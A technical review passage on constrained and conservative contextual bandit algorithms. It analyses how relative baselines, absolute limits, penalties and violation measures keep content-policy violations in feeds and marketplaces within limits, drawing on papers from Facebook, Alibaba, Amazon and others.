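Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*, applied a baseline condition to a separate metric in a live system at Facebook. The metric was the reliability of video uploads, not policy violations. When someone shares a video, the platform chooses the upload quality. Higher-quality files are larger and take longer to send, so the connection is more likely to fail or the user to give up. The team wanted to raise quality without making uploads less reliable.

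For each upload, the algorithm, TS-ASC, draws one plausible model of both metrics from what the data so far support. It then keeps the actions that satisfy

E[constraint metric of the action] ≥ (1 − α) E[constraint metric of the baseline's action]

according to that draw, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. The baseline's own action always qualifies. The check relies on a single random draw, not on a lower confidence bound, so it can wrongly pass an action. Daulton and colleagues offer no proof of safety or bound on regret and rely on experiments.

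They compared TS-ASC with two adaptations of an algorithm by Kazerouni and colleagues for baselines with unknown rewards. One adaptation applied the condition to the running total of the constraint metric, and the other applied it to each choice. The simulation had 100 arms with four features each, and the highest-earning arm always broke the condition. Over 1,000 random versions, the cumulative adaptation had low regret but eventually broke the per-choice condition more than 40% of the time at the larger values of α. The per-choice adaptation always met the condition but hardly moved from the baseline. TS-ASC had low regret and met the condition with high probability, although it broke it slightly more often in the early rounds and occasionally later.

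The simulated problem was in one respect easier than enforcing a content policy, because the learner could improve on the baseline in both reward and the constraint metric. The baseline ranked only twentieth on the constraint metric among the thirty arms with the highest rewards. TS-ASC's final constraint metric was 22% above the baseline's with α = 0.1 and 31% above it with α = 0.0001. Under a content policy, a learner that starts from plain items has no alternative with a lower violation rate, so any gain in engagement has to use up some of the allowance.

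In the live application, which handled millions of uploads a day, the learner used 39 features of the video, device and connection to choose among four upload qualities, from 360p to 1080p. A failed upload received no reward, and a successful one received a larger reward at higher quality. The team tuned the reward sizes and α in A/B tests, with a search procedure that used earlier results to choose the next setting. The goal was to raise the share of 1080p videos that kept their full quality without reducing overall reliability.

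Every policy that used ordinary Thompson sampling, without the constraint, reduced reliability. With the constraint, many settings improved both quality and reliability. When α was close to zero, reliability did not fall, however large the reward for a 1080p upload. This result is the most relevant to content policy because it suggests that the constraint can hold even when the operator has set the reward badly. The results are presented as charts of percentage changes, with no overall figure for the gain in quality. Some settings tested on real users during the search made uploads less reliable, so the tuning lacked the protection the finished policy was meant to provide.

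Daulton and colleagues check every choice, not just the total, to keep the system fair. If they checked only the total, high-quality uploads could fail more often while low-quality ones stayed as reliable as before. A multiplier that controls only the platform-wide violation rate has the same weakness.

Their inequality needs care when the metric is a violation rate, because it sets a floor under a desirable quantity. An operator might therefore apply it to the share of items that keep the rules, which is 0.99 for the plain baseline. With α = 0.1, the floor is 0.891, which permits a violation rate of 10.9%, almost eleven times the baseline's. Edgy items keep the rules at a rate of 0.95, which is above the floor, and the learner settles on them. Matching the earlier ceiling of 1.1% requires an α of about 0.001.

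### Violations inherited from the baseline

A relative condition is only as strict as the policy it refers to. A baseline that shows only edgy items has a violation rate of 5%, so α = 0.1 permits 5.5%, although the operator's limit is 3%. Even α = 0 would permit 5% indefinitely. If the baseline is an engagement-trained learner that has already drifted to violating items, the ceiling is 55%. No type of item in the example reaches that rate, so the condition has no effect. Daulton and colleagues similarly note that if the baseline treats some groups unfairly, the condition perpetuates the inequity and only prevents it from growing by more than α.

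The guarantee also depends on when the baseline is measured. During Facebook's demotion failure of 2021 and 2022, views of misinformation rose by as much as 30%. A baseline measured at the peak would have included that increase, so allowing 10% above it would have permitted 43% more views of misinformation than before the surge.

Updating the baseline can also loosen the condition, just as YouTube's guardrails would loosen if engineers set each one at the previous model's level. If an operator starts from plain items, allows each new policy 10% more violations than its baseline, and makes that policy the next baseline, the violation rate can pass 3% at the twelfth replacement. Keeping the original baseline as the reference would prevent this, as would an absolute limit on that rate.

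## Bandits with a separate limit on violations

A conservative bandit limits violations relative to what the baseline policy shows. A bandit with a separate limit observes a cost alongside the reward and keeps that cost below an absolute limit τ. The operator must decide whether τ applies to each item, each round, the average over a long run, or the total number of violations.

### Four kinds of limit

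A per-item limit requires every item shown to have a violation probability of at most τ. In the invented example, with τ = 0.03, only plain items qualify, so the reward is 0.50.

A per-round limit applies to the policy's expected cost in each round, before the policy draws an item. The even mix of plain and edgy items just meets this limit and earns 0.55, even though an edgy item on its own would exceed it.

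A long-run limit applies only to the average cost over the whole run. The best achievable reward is again 0.55, because any sequence of policies can be replaced by its average, which has the same total reward and cost. Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues make this point in *Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2026). But a long-run limit also permits much less even sequences. A learner that shows violating items in 4.1% of rounds and plain items in the rest has an average violation rate of

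0.041 × 0.50 + 0.959 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03.

It earns only 0.512 per round but meets the limit. It would still meet the limit if it showed all its violating items in one stretch of about 408 rounds out of 10,000, with a violation rate of 50% throughout that stretch.

The last kind of limit is a total budget, studied under the name "bandits with knapsacks". Each choice uses up a random amount of a fixed budget, and the run ends when nothing is left. Suppose the budget is 300 violations over 10,000 showings. A learner that showed only violating items would exhaust it after about 600 showings, with a total reward of 480. The even mix of plain and edgy items would last for roughly the whole run and earn about 5,500. The early stop makes the learner ration its violations and guarantees that the total stays within the budget. However, a platform cannot stop showing a feed. It would need a fallback that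 never breaks the rules, and even plain items have a violation rate of 1%.

| Limit | Best reward per round | Highest violation rate permitted in a round |
|---|---|---|
| Per item | 0.50 | 1% |
| Per round, in expectation | 0.55 | 3% |
| Long-run average | 0.55 | 50%, in up to 4.1% of rounds |
| Total budget of 300 | About 0.55 | 50%, for about 600 rounds |

### Cancellation

Whether a learner has kept a limit over time depends on how we add up its excesses. Let eₜ be the policy's expected cost in round t minus τ, which is negative when the round stays below the limit. The simplest measure is the final total, e₁ + … + e_T. In this total, rounds below the limit offset rounds above it, which is called cancellation. This happened in the earlier example of a multiplier with a large step size, where the first round had a violation rate of 50%, but 23 rounds of plain items brought the total excess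 down to 0.01.

Counting only the positive part of each excess prevents this:

positive violation = max(0, e₁) + … + max(0, e_T).

*Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) and *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) both use this measure. The latter points out that a learner can no longer make up for large early violations by playing safe later. Ben Yahmed and colleagues add that the measure discourages a learner from swinging between excessive caution and severe violation while exploring.

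*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) uses the term "budget violation" for a measure that falls between these two, the largest total excess over the limit in any stretch of consecutive rounds. Rounds below the limit can offset later excesses within a stretch, but a month with few violations does not offset a later month with many, because the stretch can start after the first month. The table applies all three measures to four sequences of 10,000 rounds, each with an average violation rate of 3%.

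| Policy over 10,000 rounds | Final total | Worst stretch | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of plain and edgy in every round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain and edgy in alternate rounds | 0 | 0.02 | 100 |
| Violating in one round of about 25, otherwise plain | 0 | About 0.5 | 192 |
| The same violating rounds in one block | 0 | 192 | 192 |

The budget measure is the only one that distinguishes occasional bad rounds from a long bad period, and only positive violation can tell a steady mix from a policy that repeatedly exceeds the limit by a small amount.

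All three measures use the policy's expected cost rather than the cost of the item it drew. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, explain why this matters for positive violation. Using the cost of each drawn item would make even the best policy accumulate violation in proportion to T, because it shows an edgy item half the time and each one exceeds the limit by 0.02. Using observed rule-breaking, recorded as 1 or 0, would give an all-plain feed a violation of about 97 over 10,000 rounds, even though it breaks the rules at a third of the permitted rate.

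### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett designed algorithms that keep every round within the limit with high probability. These require a safe action, one that the operator already knows has a cost c₀ below τ, because otherwise the first choice could break the limit. In the example, plain items are the safe action, with c₀ = 0.01 and a reward r₀ of 0.50.

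The simplest of the algorithms, OPB, treats each type of item separately and applies a per-round limit. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes an upper confidence bound on the reward of each type and another on its cost.
2. It considers every way of dividing the probability among the types, and keeps those with an expected cost of at most τ when every cost is at its upper bound. Showing only the safe action always qualifies.
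3. Among these it picks the division with the highest expected reward when every reward is at its upper bound. It then draws an item, observes the reward and cost, and updates its estimates.

In symbols, with πₐ as the probability of type a, the learner solves

maximise Σ πₐ × (highest plausible reward of a)
subject to Σ πₐ × (highest plausible cost of a) ≤ τ.

The learner uses optimistic estimates of reward, which lead it to explore, and pessimistic estimates of cost, which limit how much it tries each option to amounts that are safe even in the worst case. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that there is always a best solution that uses at most two types, which makes it quick to compute.

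Suppose the learner knows nothing about edgy items, so any of them might break the rules. The share q of slots it gives them must satisfy 0.01(1 − q) + q ≤ 0.03, so q can be at most about 2%. The learner can therefore give an untested type one slot in fifty from the first round, whereas the conservative condition on cost, with α = 0.1, required 989 plain items before each new one.

The share of edgy items then grows slowly. With a run of ten million showings and a 5% risk of error, the confidence interval around a type's average cost extends about √(43/n) in each direction after n showings of that type. Edgy items can take a quarter of the slots once the learner has shown about 27,000 of them, and 40% after about 430,000. Their share approaches one half but never passes it. Violating items have to pass the same check, so the learner can test them without gradually showing them more often.

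The pessimism creates a difficulty for the proof. The even mix of plain and edgy items is within the limit, but the learner cannot verify this while the cost of edgy items is uncertain, and it might settle for plain items and never find out. The remedy is to widen the reward intervals by a factor of

1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀),

while leaving the cost intervals as they are. A mix with a small share of uncertain items then has an optimistic reward at least as high as the true reward of the best policy, so the learner keeps testing them. In the example the factor is 51.

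OPLB extends the method to items described by features. It estimates one set of weights for reward and another for cost, so showing one item also improves the estimates for items with similar features. But the optimisation problem in each round can be too hard to solve exactly. Pacchiano and colleagues also analyse a version that replaces the weighted sums with more general functions, but only for a limit that holds in expectation.

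A per-item limit is harder to enforce. Learning under such a limit is impossible when item types are separate and have no features, because showing plain items reveals nothing about how likely edgy ones are to violate policy, and showing an edgy item to find out may itself break the limit. LC-LUCB, the algorithm for per-item limits, assumes that the learner can choose any point between the safe action and every alternative. This is reasonable for a drug dose, which a doctor can raise gradually, but not for a feed, which has to show whole videos.

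Pacchiano and colleagues tested LC-LUCB on simulated problems whose costs did not represent anything specific. With ten features and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it met the limit and had lower regret than an earlier method based on Thompson sampling. Learning was harder at the lower limits, although even 0.2 is far above the violation rate a platform would accept.

### Why rare violations weaken the guarantee

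The regret of LC-LUCB and OPLB is at most of order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) × d√T,

apart from logarithms, where d is the number of features. For OPB, with K types of item, √(KT) replaces d√T. The √T part is what an ordinary bandit learner pays too. The ratio (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) is the price of the limit: its numerator is the most that the safe action could fall short of the highest possible reward, and its denominator is the margin by which the safe action stays below the limit.

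In the example the ratio is 0.50/0.02 = 25. With a limit of five violations in 10,000 showings, τ = 0.0005, plain items would no longer be safe, and the operator would need a stock of more thoroughly reviewed items. The margin cannot exceed the limit, whatever the safe action is, so even if these items never broke a rule and still earned 0.50, the ratio would be 0.50/0.0005 = 1,000. If they occasionally broke a rule, it would be higher.

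A small margin weakens the guarantee that the learner will eventually earn more than the safe action, but the protection against violations still holds in every round. For OPB in the example, with three types of item, ten million showings and a 5% risk of error, the full regret bound is about 9.4 million, while a feed of only plain items loses 500,000 compared with the best policy. The bound drops below the plain feed's loss only after about 4.6 billion showings. With a ratio of 1,000 instead of 25 and the same possible gain, this would take about 9 trillion showings.

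Part of this comes from a loose bound in the analysis. The proof uses 1 − r₀ only as an upper bound on how much better the best policy could be than the safe action. In the example, the true difference is 0.05, and 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, which is also the value of the multiplier at the optimum. An operator who knew in advance that the gain was at most 0.05 could widen the reward intervals by a factor of 6 instead of 51.

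But some of the price is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there are problems on which its regret is at least

(1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²),

provided that the run is long enough. This is only about 60 with a margin of 0.02, but about 95,000 with a margin of 0.0005. If the margin is as small as 1/√T, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can be sure of learning. Whether the square in this formula is the right power remains an open question.

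Rare violations are also slow to measure. With the interval used above, the learner needs about 170 million showings of one type to know its violation rate to within 0.0005. That interval's width depends only on the number of showings, so intervals that account for the small variance of rare events would be narrower, but the learner would still have to wait for enough violations to occur. If the operator does not know r₀ and c₀, the algorithms first have to show only the safe action to estimate them, at a loss of order (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)² times a logarithm. The fraction is 1,250 in the example and two million when the margin τ − c₀ is 0.0005.

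A platform usually has separate rules on topics such as nudity, hate speech and spam, and may want a limit for each. The algorithms can handle several limits at once by mixing types of item, and they need at most one more type than there are limits. The smallest margin then determines the regret bound, so one very strict rule can slow down learning for the whole feed.

### Learning without a known safe action

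An operator who tolerates some violations during learning does not need a safe action. The learner then estimates both reward and cost optimistically, and rules out a policy only once the data show that it exceeds the limit.

With the same confidence intervals as before, such a learner could fill the feed with violating items until it had shown about 200 of them, resulting in about 90 more violations than the limit allows. It could do the same with edgy items for about 108,000 showings, resulting in about 2,160 more violations than the limit allows. Most of the excess comes from items only slightly above the limit, because a small difference takes many more observations to detect than a large one.

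Ben Yahmed and colleagues show how the choice between optimism and pessimism about the constraint affects whether regret or violation grows faster. Their constraint sets a minimum revenue for each arm, such as a film platform might promise each supplier. Both of their algorithms solve a linear program with estimated revenues in every round. OLP, which is optimistic about the constraint, has regret that grows only with a power of log T, but its positive violation grows with √T. OPLP is pessimistic about the constraint, so its regret grows with √T and its positive violation only with a power of log T. OPLP also requires that some policy exceed all the minimums by a margin, while OLP only requires that some policy meet them. A lower bound shows that these rates are close to the best possible in general.

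An operator enforcing a content policy can therefore choose whether learning causes lost clicks or extra violations. Over a million showings √T is 1,000, so either number would be about a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms. OPLP would be the natural choice if each violation does real harm. Violations matter less in the revenue setting, since a supplier who earns too little one week can receive more the next.

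Most of these methods still require that a policy with a margin exists, even if the learner doesn't know which one. This is Slater's condition, which the theory of multipliers also used. The condition holds in the example because plain items have a rate of 0.01, but it would fail if the operator set τ to exactly 0.01. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* removes the condition for episodic Markov decision processes. If costs come from a fixed distribution, its algorithm keeps both regret and positive violation at order √T. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, reach √T regret and √T log T cumulative violation in online convex optimisation. In that setting, the learner picks a point from a continuous set in each round instead of an item from a list.

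A fixed distribution is a strong assumption for a feed, because people who post rule-breaking material change their methods and platforms rewrite their rules. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than T if constraints can change arbitrarily from round to round. They therefore measure how much the constraints change, using a quantity C. It is the distance between the actual average costs and the fixed set of costs that fits them best, summed over all rounds.

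If the learner sees only the cost of the item it showed, the algorithm's positive violation is of order √T + C and its regret is of order √T + C√T. Suppose a new rule lowers the violation probability of edgy items from 5% to 1% halfway through 10,000 rounds. Then C is 5,000 × 0.04 = 200. The violation bound rises by 200, which is tolerable, but C√T is 20,000, more than the number of rounds, so the regret bound is vacuous. If the learner sees the cost of every item after each round, shown or not, both bounds are of order √T + C. A platform can approximate this by scoring every candidate with an integrity classifier, but the scores have to be accurate, which the section on classifier errors discusses.

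### A penalty recomputed in every round

The multiplier update described earlier took 103 rounds of excess to raise λ to 2.5. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) instead recalculates the penalty each round from the current cost estimates, without counting past excesses.

Their starting point is SquareCB, a contextual bandit algorithm that can use any regression model to predict the loss of each action (the negative of reward, up to a constant). The action with the lowest predicted loss gets most of the probability. Each other action gets

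1/(K + γ × gap),

where K is the number of actions, the gap is the difference between its predicted loss and the lowest one, and γ controls how quickly exploration falls as the gap grows. The constrained version adds a second model for cost and ranks actions by predicted loss plus μ times predicted cost. The weight μ follows three rules:

- If the policy's estimated cost is within the limit at μ = 0, there is no penalty.
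- Otherwise μ takes the smallest value that brings the estimated cost down to the limit. If the estimated cost jumps past the limit at that value, the learner mixes the policies on either side of the jump so that the cost equals the limit exactly.
- If even the largest permitted weight is not enough, the learner uses that weight.

In the example, a learner with correct estimates and negligible exploration would set μ to 2.5 in the first round and show plain and edgy items half the time each. The algorithm thus breaks the tie, which a fixed penalty does not, and it does so without the alternation between rounds that the multiplier needs. Because the calculation ignores past rounds, the learner cannot use slack from earlier rounds to exceed the limit later.

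Pandit and colleagues assume that the true average losses and costs are among the functions their models can represent, and that the models' total squared prediction error E grows slowly. They also assume that some policy stays below the limit by a known margin. Under these conditions,

positive violation is at most of order √(KTE), and
regret is at most of order √(KTE)/margin.

The largest permitted weight is 2/margin, or 100 in the example. A smaller margin weakens the regret bound, as in Pacchiano and colleagues' analysis, but leaves the violation bound unchanged. The algorithm can exceed the limit while its cost estimates are still poor, because it is not restricted to choices it has verified as safe.

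The regret bound also holds when regret counts only the rounds in which the learner earns less than the best policy within the limit. Under this count, a learner can't get negative regret by ignoring the limit, as it did in the example at the start. A policy can earn more than the best compliant one only by exceeding the limit, and the gain is at most the optimal multiplier times the excess. An all-edgy feed exceeds the limit by 0.02 and gains 0.05, which is exactly the maximum at a multiplier of 2.5.

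The basic version limits the average violation rate across users or situations and requires knowing how often each situation occurs. A second version applies the limit separately in each situation and doesn't require this knowledge, even if an adversary chooses the order in which situations arrive. For a feed, the second version would rule out a violation rate of 30% for a tenth of the users and zero for everyone else. However, it requires a sufficiently safe policy in every situation, which may be hard to find for someone who follows only accounts that break the rules.

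The tests used simulations of a drone and a building, not recommendations. In the first, the learner chose among six controllers and had to keep the drone's average overshoot of its target height below 1.75 centimetres. In the second, it chose among eight thermostat schedules and had to limit discomfort while saving energy. Positive violation was 6 to 9 times lower than with two methods that set the penalty from accumulated excess, one of which was the ordinary multiplier. In the drone test, total regret at the end was also lower, at 57, compared with 94 and 88 for the other two methods.

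Most of the difference arose early in training. On the drone, the older methods began with a penalty of zero and took about 10,000 episodes to settle, and that period accounted for more than half of their violation. The new method settled within 1,000 episodes. Later, the older methods' penalties varied about three times as much as the new method's, and their policies crossed the limit more often.

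When Pandit and colleagues capped the weight at 0.1 in the building test, below the 0.31 that the limit required, discomfort stayed at almost three times the limit for the whole run. An operator who overestimates the margin could set the cap too low in the same way. Very tight limits were harder to learn, as the theory predicts. On the drone, regret after 20,000 episodes was 2 with a limit of 2 centimetres and 104 with a limit of half a centimetre. Overshoot and discomfort are also easier to learn than rule-breaking because every episode yields a graded measurement, while a violation that occurs once in 2,000 showings gives the cost model very little to learn from.

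### What noise in the measured cost makes impossible

Aggarwal asks what any algorithm can achieve if it sees the constraint value only with random error. His setting is online convex optimisation in which an adversary can change the reward and the constraint in every round. The benchmark is the best single action that satisfies the constraint in every round, not just on average. The results depend on how one measures violation:

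- For positive violation, if the learner does not know the distribution of the noise, no algorithm can guarantee that both regret and violation grow more slowly than T. In the worst case, the larger of the two is at least T/6 times the noise's standard deviation, or T/6 if that deviation exceeds 1.
- If the noise is Gaussian with a known variance, the lower bound for positive violation is slightly weaker, of order T(log log T/log T)². No algorithm can then keep both regret and violation below a power of T smaller than 1.
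- For the final total or the worst stretch, regret of order √T is compatible with violation of order √(T log T). The logarithm is unavoidable: holding violation to order √T would make regret grow in proportion to T.

The proof for unknown noise compares two cases that the learner cannot distinguish. Either the constraint is fixed and the measurement is off by a random amount, or the measurement is exact and the constraint itself moves by that amount. A platform faces the same ambiguity if its measured violation rate changes from day to day. If only the measurement varies, the feed can operate right at the limit. If the content varies, a feed that averages 3% exceeds the limit on many days, and staying below it every day requires a more cautious policy.

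These lower bounds are consistent with the √T guarantees of Stradi and colleagues and Pandit and colleagues, which assume that costs come from a stable source and compare the learner with a policy that only has to meet the limit on average. Under those conditions, noise cancels out as observations accumulate. If the content keeps changing, however, the bounds suggest that an operator should not expect a learning algorithm to enforce a strict daily limit from noisy measurements alone.

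Aggarwal proposes an algorithm, LEDGER, that achieves the rates for the worst stretch without needing a policy that has a margin. It keeps a running balance of measured excess, resets the balance to zero whenever it goes negative, and raises the penalty exponentially as the balance grows. It adds signed measurements rather than only their positive parts because noise makes the positive parts too large on average. If the true excess is zero and the noise is Gaussian, the expected positive part is about 0.4 standard deviations. An operator who reviews 1,000 random showings a day from a feed exactly at the 3% limit would therefore record an average daily excess of about 0.2 percentage points by counting only the positive parts.

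## Constrained bandits tested on recommendation and marketplace tasks

The algorithms in the previous section have so far kept costs within their limits mostly in simulations of drones, thermostats or arbitrary costs. Real recommendation and marketplace data are harder because the cost may rise with the reward, as it does when violating content is popular, and the learner may have only predictions of the cost. Few studies on such data constrain rule-breaking itself, so their results apply to content policy only to the extent that the quantity they constrain shares these difficulties.

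### Rules learned from a teacher's examples

Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation*, demonstrated a film recommender that nobody gives an explicit set of rules. A parent might mark some films as suitable for a child and others as unsuitable, and the system infers the rest. Their follow-up, *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (2019), sets out and tests the algorithm, Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling. It works in two phases:

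1. In the teaching phase, the learner makes a choice in each round and a teacher reveals whether the rules allow it. From these answers the learner estimates how the features of a situation predict whether each arm is permitted.
2. In the recommendation phase, the teacher is gone. The learner draws one plausible model of reward and one of permissibility, as in ordinary Thompson sampling, and picks the arm with the highest

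σ × (predicted reward) + (1 − σ) × (predicted permissibility).

It then updates only its reward model. The operator sets σ (σ_online in the paper) from 0, where only the rules count, to 1, where only the reward counts.

The teaching phase in effect trains a small integrity classifier, and no later feedback corrects its mistakes. If the teacher's examples hardly covered some kind of item, the predicted permissibility of those items varies widely from draw to draw, and the learner will sometimes show them. OPB, the pessimistic algorithm of the previous section, would assume the lowest plausible permissibility for such items and show them rarely.

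For the film test, Balakrishnan and colleagues took the 100 most active users and the 1,000 most-rated films from MovieLens, a public collection of ratings, and filled in missing ratings from those of similar users. MovieLens has no content rules, so they assigned each user a random age based on census figures and listed the genres forbidden to each age group. A film with at least one forbidden genre was off limits. The films used for teaching did not appear in the test. The arms were users rather than films, so the learner was given a film and chose which user to recommend it to.

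A second test used patient records for warfarin, a blood thinner that is hard to dose. The learner earned a reward for choosing the right dose, but under a made-up rule, patients with two randomly assigned features were supposed to get no dose.

The table shows results after 100,000 randomly chosen teaching examples. Regret here is the average reward lost per round compared with the best action, whether or not that action is allowed.

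| σ | Film violations in 50,000 rounds | Film regret | Warfarin violations in 20,000 rounds | Warfarin regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.277 | 143 | 0.755 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.222 | 170 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 212 | 0.193 | 4,151 | 0.392 |
| 0.75 | 2,417 | 0.181 | 4,997 | 0.367 |
| 1 | 27,654 | 0.181 | 5,114 | 0.367 |
| Rules given exactly | 0 | 0.229 | 0 | 0.526 |

With films, following the rules reduces reward only slightly. Moving from σ = 1 to σ = 0.5 removes over 99% of the violations and lowers reward by 0.012 per round. At σ = 0.25, the learner's regret is 0.007 lower than that of an agent that knows the rules exactly. The paper reports this as the learner doing better, but the gap means little because the agent's regret ranges from 0.215 to 0.229 across runs that differ only in the amount of teaching, which it does not use. The paper also claims zero violations at σ = 0.25, although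 its table shows an average of 4.6.

Obeying the rules reduced reward only slightly because of how the test was designed. Ages were random, so the rules were unrelated to what people liked, and a learner barred from offering a horror film to one user could usually find another who would rate it as highly. A feed has to choose items for a given user, and the items that violate policy also earn more reward. Warfarin is the better comparison for that problem, since obeying the rule forfeits the reward for every patient it covers. At σ = 0.5, the learner still committed 81% as many violations as it did with no weight on the rules.

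### Why a blend is not a limit

If predicted permissibility is 1 − p, with p the violation probability, dividing the blended score by σ turns it into

r − ((1 − σ)/σ) × p + a constant.

This is equivalent to the fixed penalty with λ = (1 − σ)/σ. As σ falls, the feed in the invented example switches from violating to edgy items at about 0.69 and from edgy to plain ones at about 0.29, values that one could not guess from the 3% limit.

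In the two tests, the same weight of 0.5 left under 1% of the unconstrained violations in one and 81% in the other. More teaching examples did not reliably reduce violations. When the learner chose its own teaching examples by Thompson sampling, warfarin violations at σ = 0.25 rose from 1,488 after 5,000 examples to 4,714 after 100,000. An operator who had tuned σ on the smaller set would have had about three times as many violations after adding the extra data, which should have made the system safer.

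For films, too, the learner learned the rules better from random examples than from those selected by Thompson sampling. At σ = 0, it made no mistakes after 100,000 random examples, but 489 after the same number selected by Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling favors choices it predicts are permitted and stops testing those it predicts are forbidden, which probably leaves the boundary between them uncertain. A platform that trains its classifier mostly on posts selected by its ranker could have a similar problem.

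Learning from examples is still useful when a rule is hard to write down, and it does not require blending. An operator could use the learned permissibility in any method that takes an explicit limit.

### Minimising violations under a floor on sales

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fraud Regulating Policy for E-Commerce via Constrained Contextual Bandits*, study a case much closer to content policy. Most of them worked at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, where some sellers hire people to visit their shops and place fake orders, which raises the shops in the ranking. Blocking all of these sellers would also lose real sales, and the fraud detector sometimes flags honest sellers.

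The usual remedy was a fixed penalty on fraudulent sellers' ranking scores. Hu and colleagues explain that this penalty was hard to set because its effect depends on how many alternative sellers a query has. With few alternatives, the fraudulent sellers stay on the page whatever the penalty, but with many, a small penalty removes them completely.

They therefore put a valve in front of the ranker. For each query, it either blocks all known fraudulent sellers or lets them all through, with a probability that depends on the buyer and the query. Blocking them on 40% of otherwise identical queries removes 40% of their impressions, whatever the ranking scores are. A ranker with a fixed penalty lacks this randomisation. In the invented example, a valve that always blocks violating items and blocks edgy ones half the time gives exactly the best mix, with a violation rate of 3% and a reward of 0.55.

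The learner's problem is to

maximise E[share of slots that go to honest sellers]
subject to E[relative change in transactions] ≥ −0.05.

To measure the change, the platform sends some queries through a separate channel without the valve and compares sales.

The algorithm keeps ten small neural networks, each of which outputs a blocking probability, and explores by picking one at random for every query. In the synthetic tests, it updated each network every 150 queries. It first used recent queries to estimate how a small change in the network's parameters would affect honest impressions and transactions. It then changed the parameters by the step, up to a fixed length, that gained the most honest impressions while keeping estimated transactions above the floor. If no step within that limit could meet the floor, it ignored impressions and moved in the direction that recovered transactions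 fastest.

On a dataset of 300,000 queries, the share of impressions going to fraudulent sellers fell from 33.2% to about 12%, and transactions fell by about 5%, the most the constraint allowed. The rival methods, which estimate rewards and transactions separately and then solve a small optimisation problem for each query, all reduced transactions by more than the constraint allowed. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of purchases. Most pages lead to none, so sales are hard to estimate from a few sampled queries. Violations in a feed are also rare.

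These figures are from offline tests, and the paper does not explain how the dataset shows what a buyer would have bought under the other valve setting. A live test on one of more than thirty traffic channels gave similar results, according to the paper, which shows them only in charts. The constraint took longer to settle in the live test because baseline sales kept changing. The method has no proven regret bound.

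### What the reversal changes

If the operator knows all rewards and violation probabilities, the two formulations lead to the same set of policies. In the example, minimizing the violation rate with a reward of at least 0.55 gives the even mix of plain and edgy items, and so does maximizing the reward with a violation rate of at most 3%.

A floor on engagement limits how far the violation rate can fall. Suppose the operator of the drifted feed, which has a reward of 0.80 and a violation rate of 50%, accepts a 5% loss of reward. The floor is then 0.76, and the cleanest feed that reaches it still has 80% violating items and a violation rate of 41%. Reducing the violation rate to 3% would mean losing 31% of the reward. The tradeoff was much better in Alibaba's marketplace, presumably because a buyer who doesn't see one seller's kettle will often buy another's. Even so, 12% of impressions went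 to sellers the platform had already identified as fraudulent.

A floor measured against an unpoliced channel also rises and falls with the reward for violating items. If that reward rises to 0.85, the unpoliced feed earns more, the floor rises to about 0.81, and the lowest achievable violation rate goes up from 41% to 42%. With a floor fixed at 0.76, the rate would have fallen to 34%, since fewer violating items would be needed to reach the floor. The comparison also requires some users to keep getting the unpoliced feed.

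The reversed problem keeps reducing violations as long as the floor leaves room, whereas a 3% limit does not reward a learner for going below 3%. It also always has a solution, because leaving the valve open meets the floor. When the learner errs, it may lose too many sales instead of showing too many fraudsters, so the platform bears part of the cost of learning. This suits an operator who would otherwise do nothing for fear of losing revenue, but not content that must stay rare regardless of lost sales.

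Because the valve uses buyer features, a learner that protects sales will probably block least for the buyers who purchase most from fraudulent sellers. The remaining exposure then concentrates on those buyers, which can also happen with a multiplier that controls only a platform-wide average.

### Separate penalties for separate domains

A platform may need its rules to hold in every language or topic, not only on average. Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Contextual Bandit Exploration*, study this problem in Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which must choose an app to handle each spoken request. Amazon regularly retrains the policy that makes this choice. It wants few unexpected changes in domains such as shopping but can tolerate more in music.

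The constraints limit how closely the new policy resembles the current one. If the current policy sends a request to two apps with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the new one uses 70% and 30%, the probabilities differ by 20 percentage points and the resemblance is 0.8. Each domain has a permitted range for this value. A policy violates a constraint when it falls outside the range, regardless of content, so a new policy could meet every constraint by copying the old one's mistakes.

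Training subtracts a penalty for each departure, with separate weights for each domain. Kachuee and Lee compare three ways of setting the weights. One uses the same constant everywhere. Another raises a weight for as long as its constraint is broken, and since the penalty is never negative, nothing brings the weight down again. Their own method uses meta-gradients, which measure how a change in the weights would have changed the result of training:

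1. Copy the policy and train the copy for one step with the current weights.
2. Measure the copy's violations on fresh data, counting every domain equally.
3. Calculate how slightly different weights would have changed that number, and adjust them accordingly.
4. Train the real policy for one step with the new weights.

The tests used about 40 million logged requests in 27 domains, with no live users. The figures are reductions in violations relative to training without constraints, averaged over domains.

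| Weights | Same floor for all domains | Stricter floors for three critical domains | Some domains must also change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 64% | 50% | 28% |
| Rising while violations last | 63% | 38% | 62% |
| Meta-gradient | 76% | 61% | 78% |

The meta-gradient method did best throughout, with almost no extra loss of reward. On a normalised scale, reward fell from 89.45 to 88.94 under the common floor, about the same as with the other weights, and to 88.41 when some domains also had to change. But 22% to 39% of the violations remained. The method balances constraints against one another and does not guarantee that any of them will be met.

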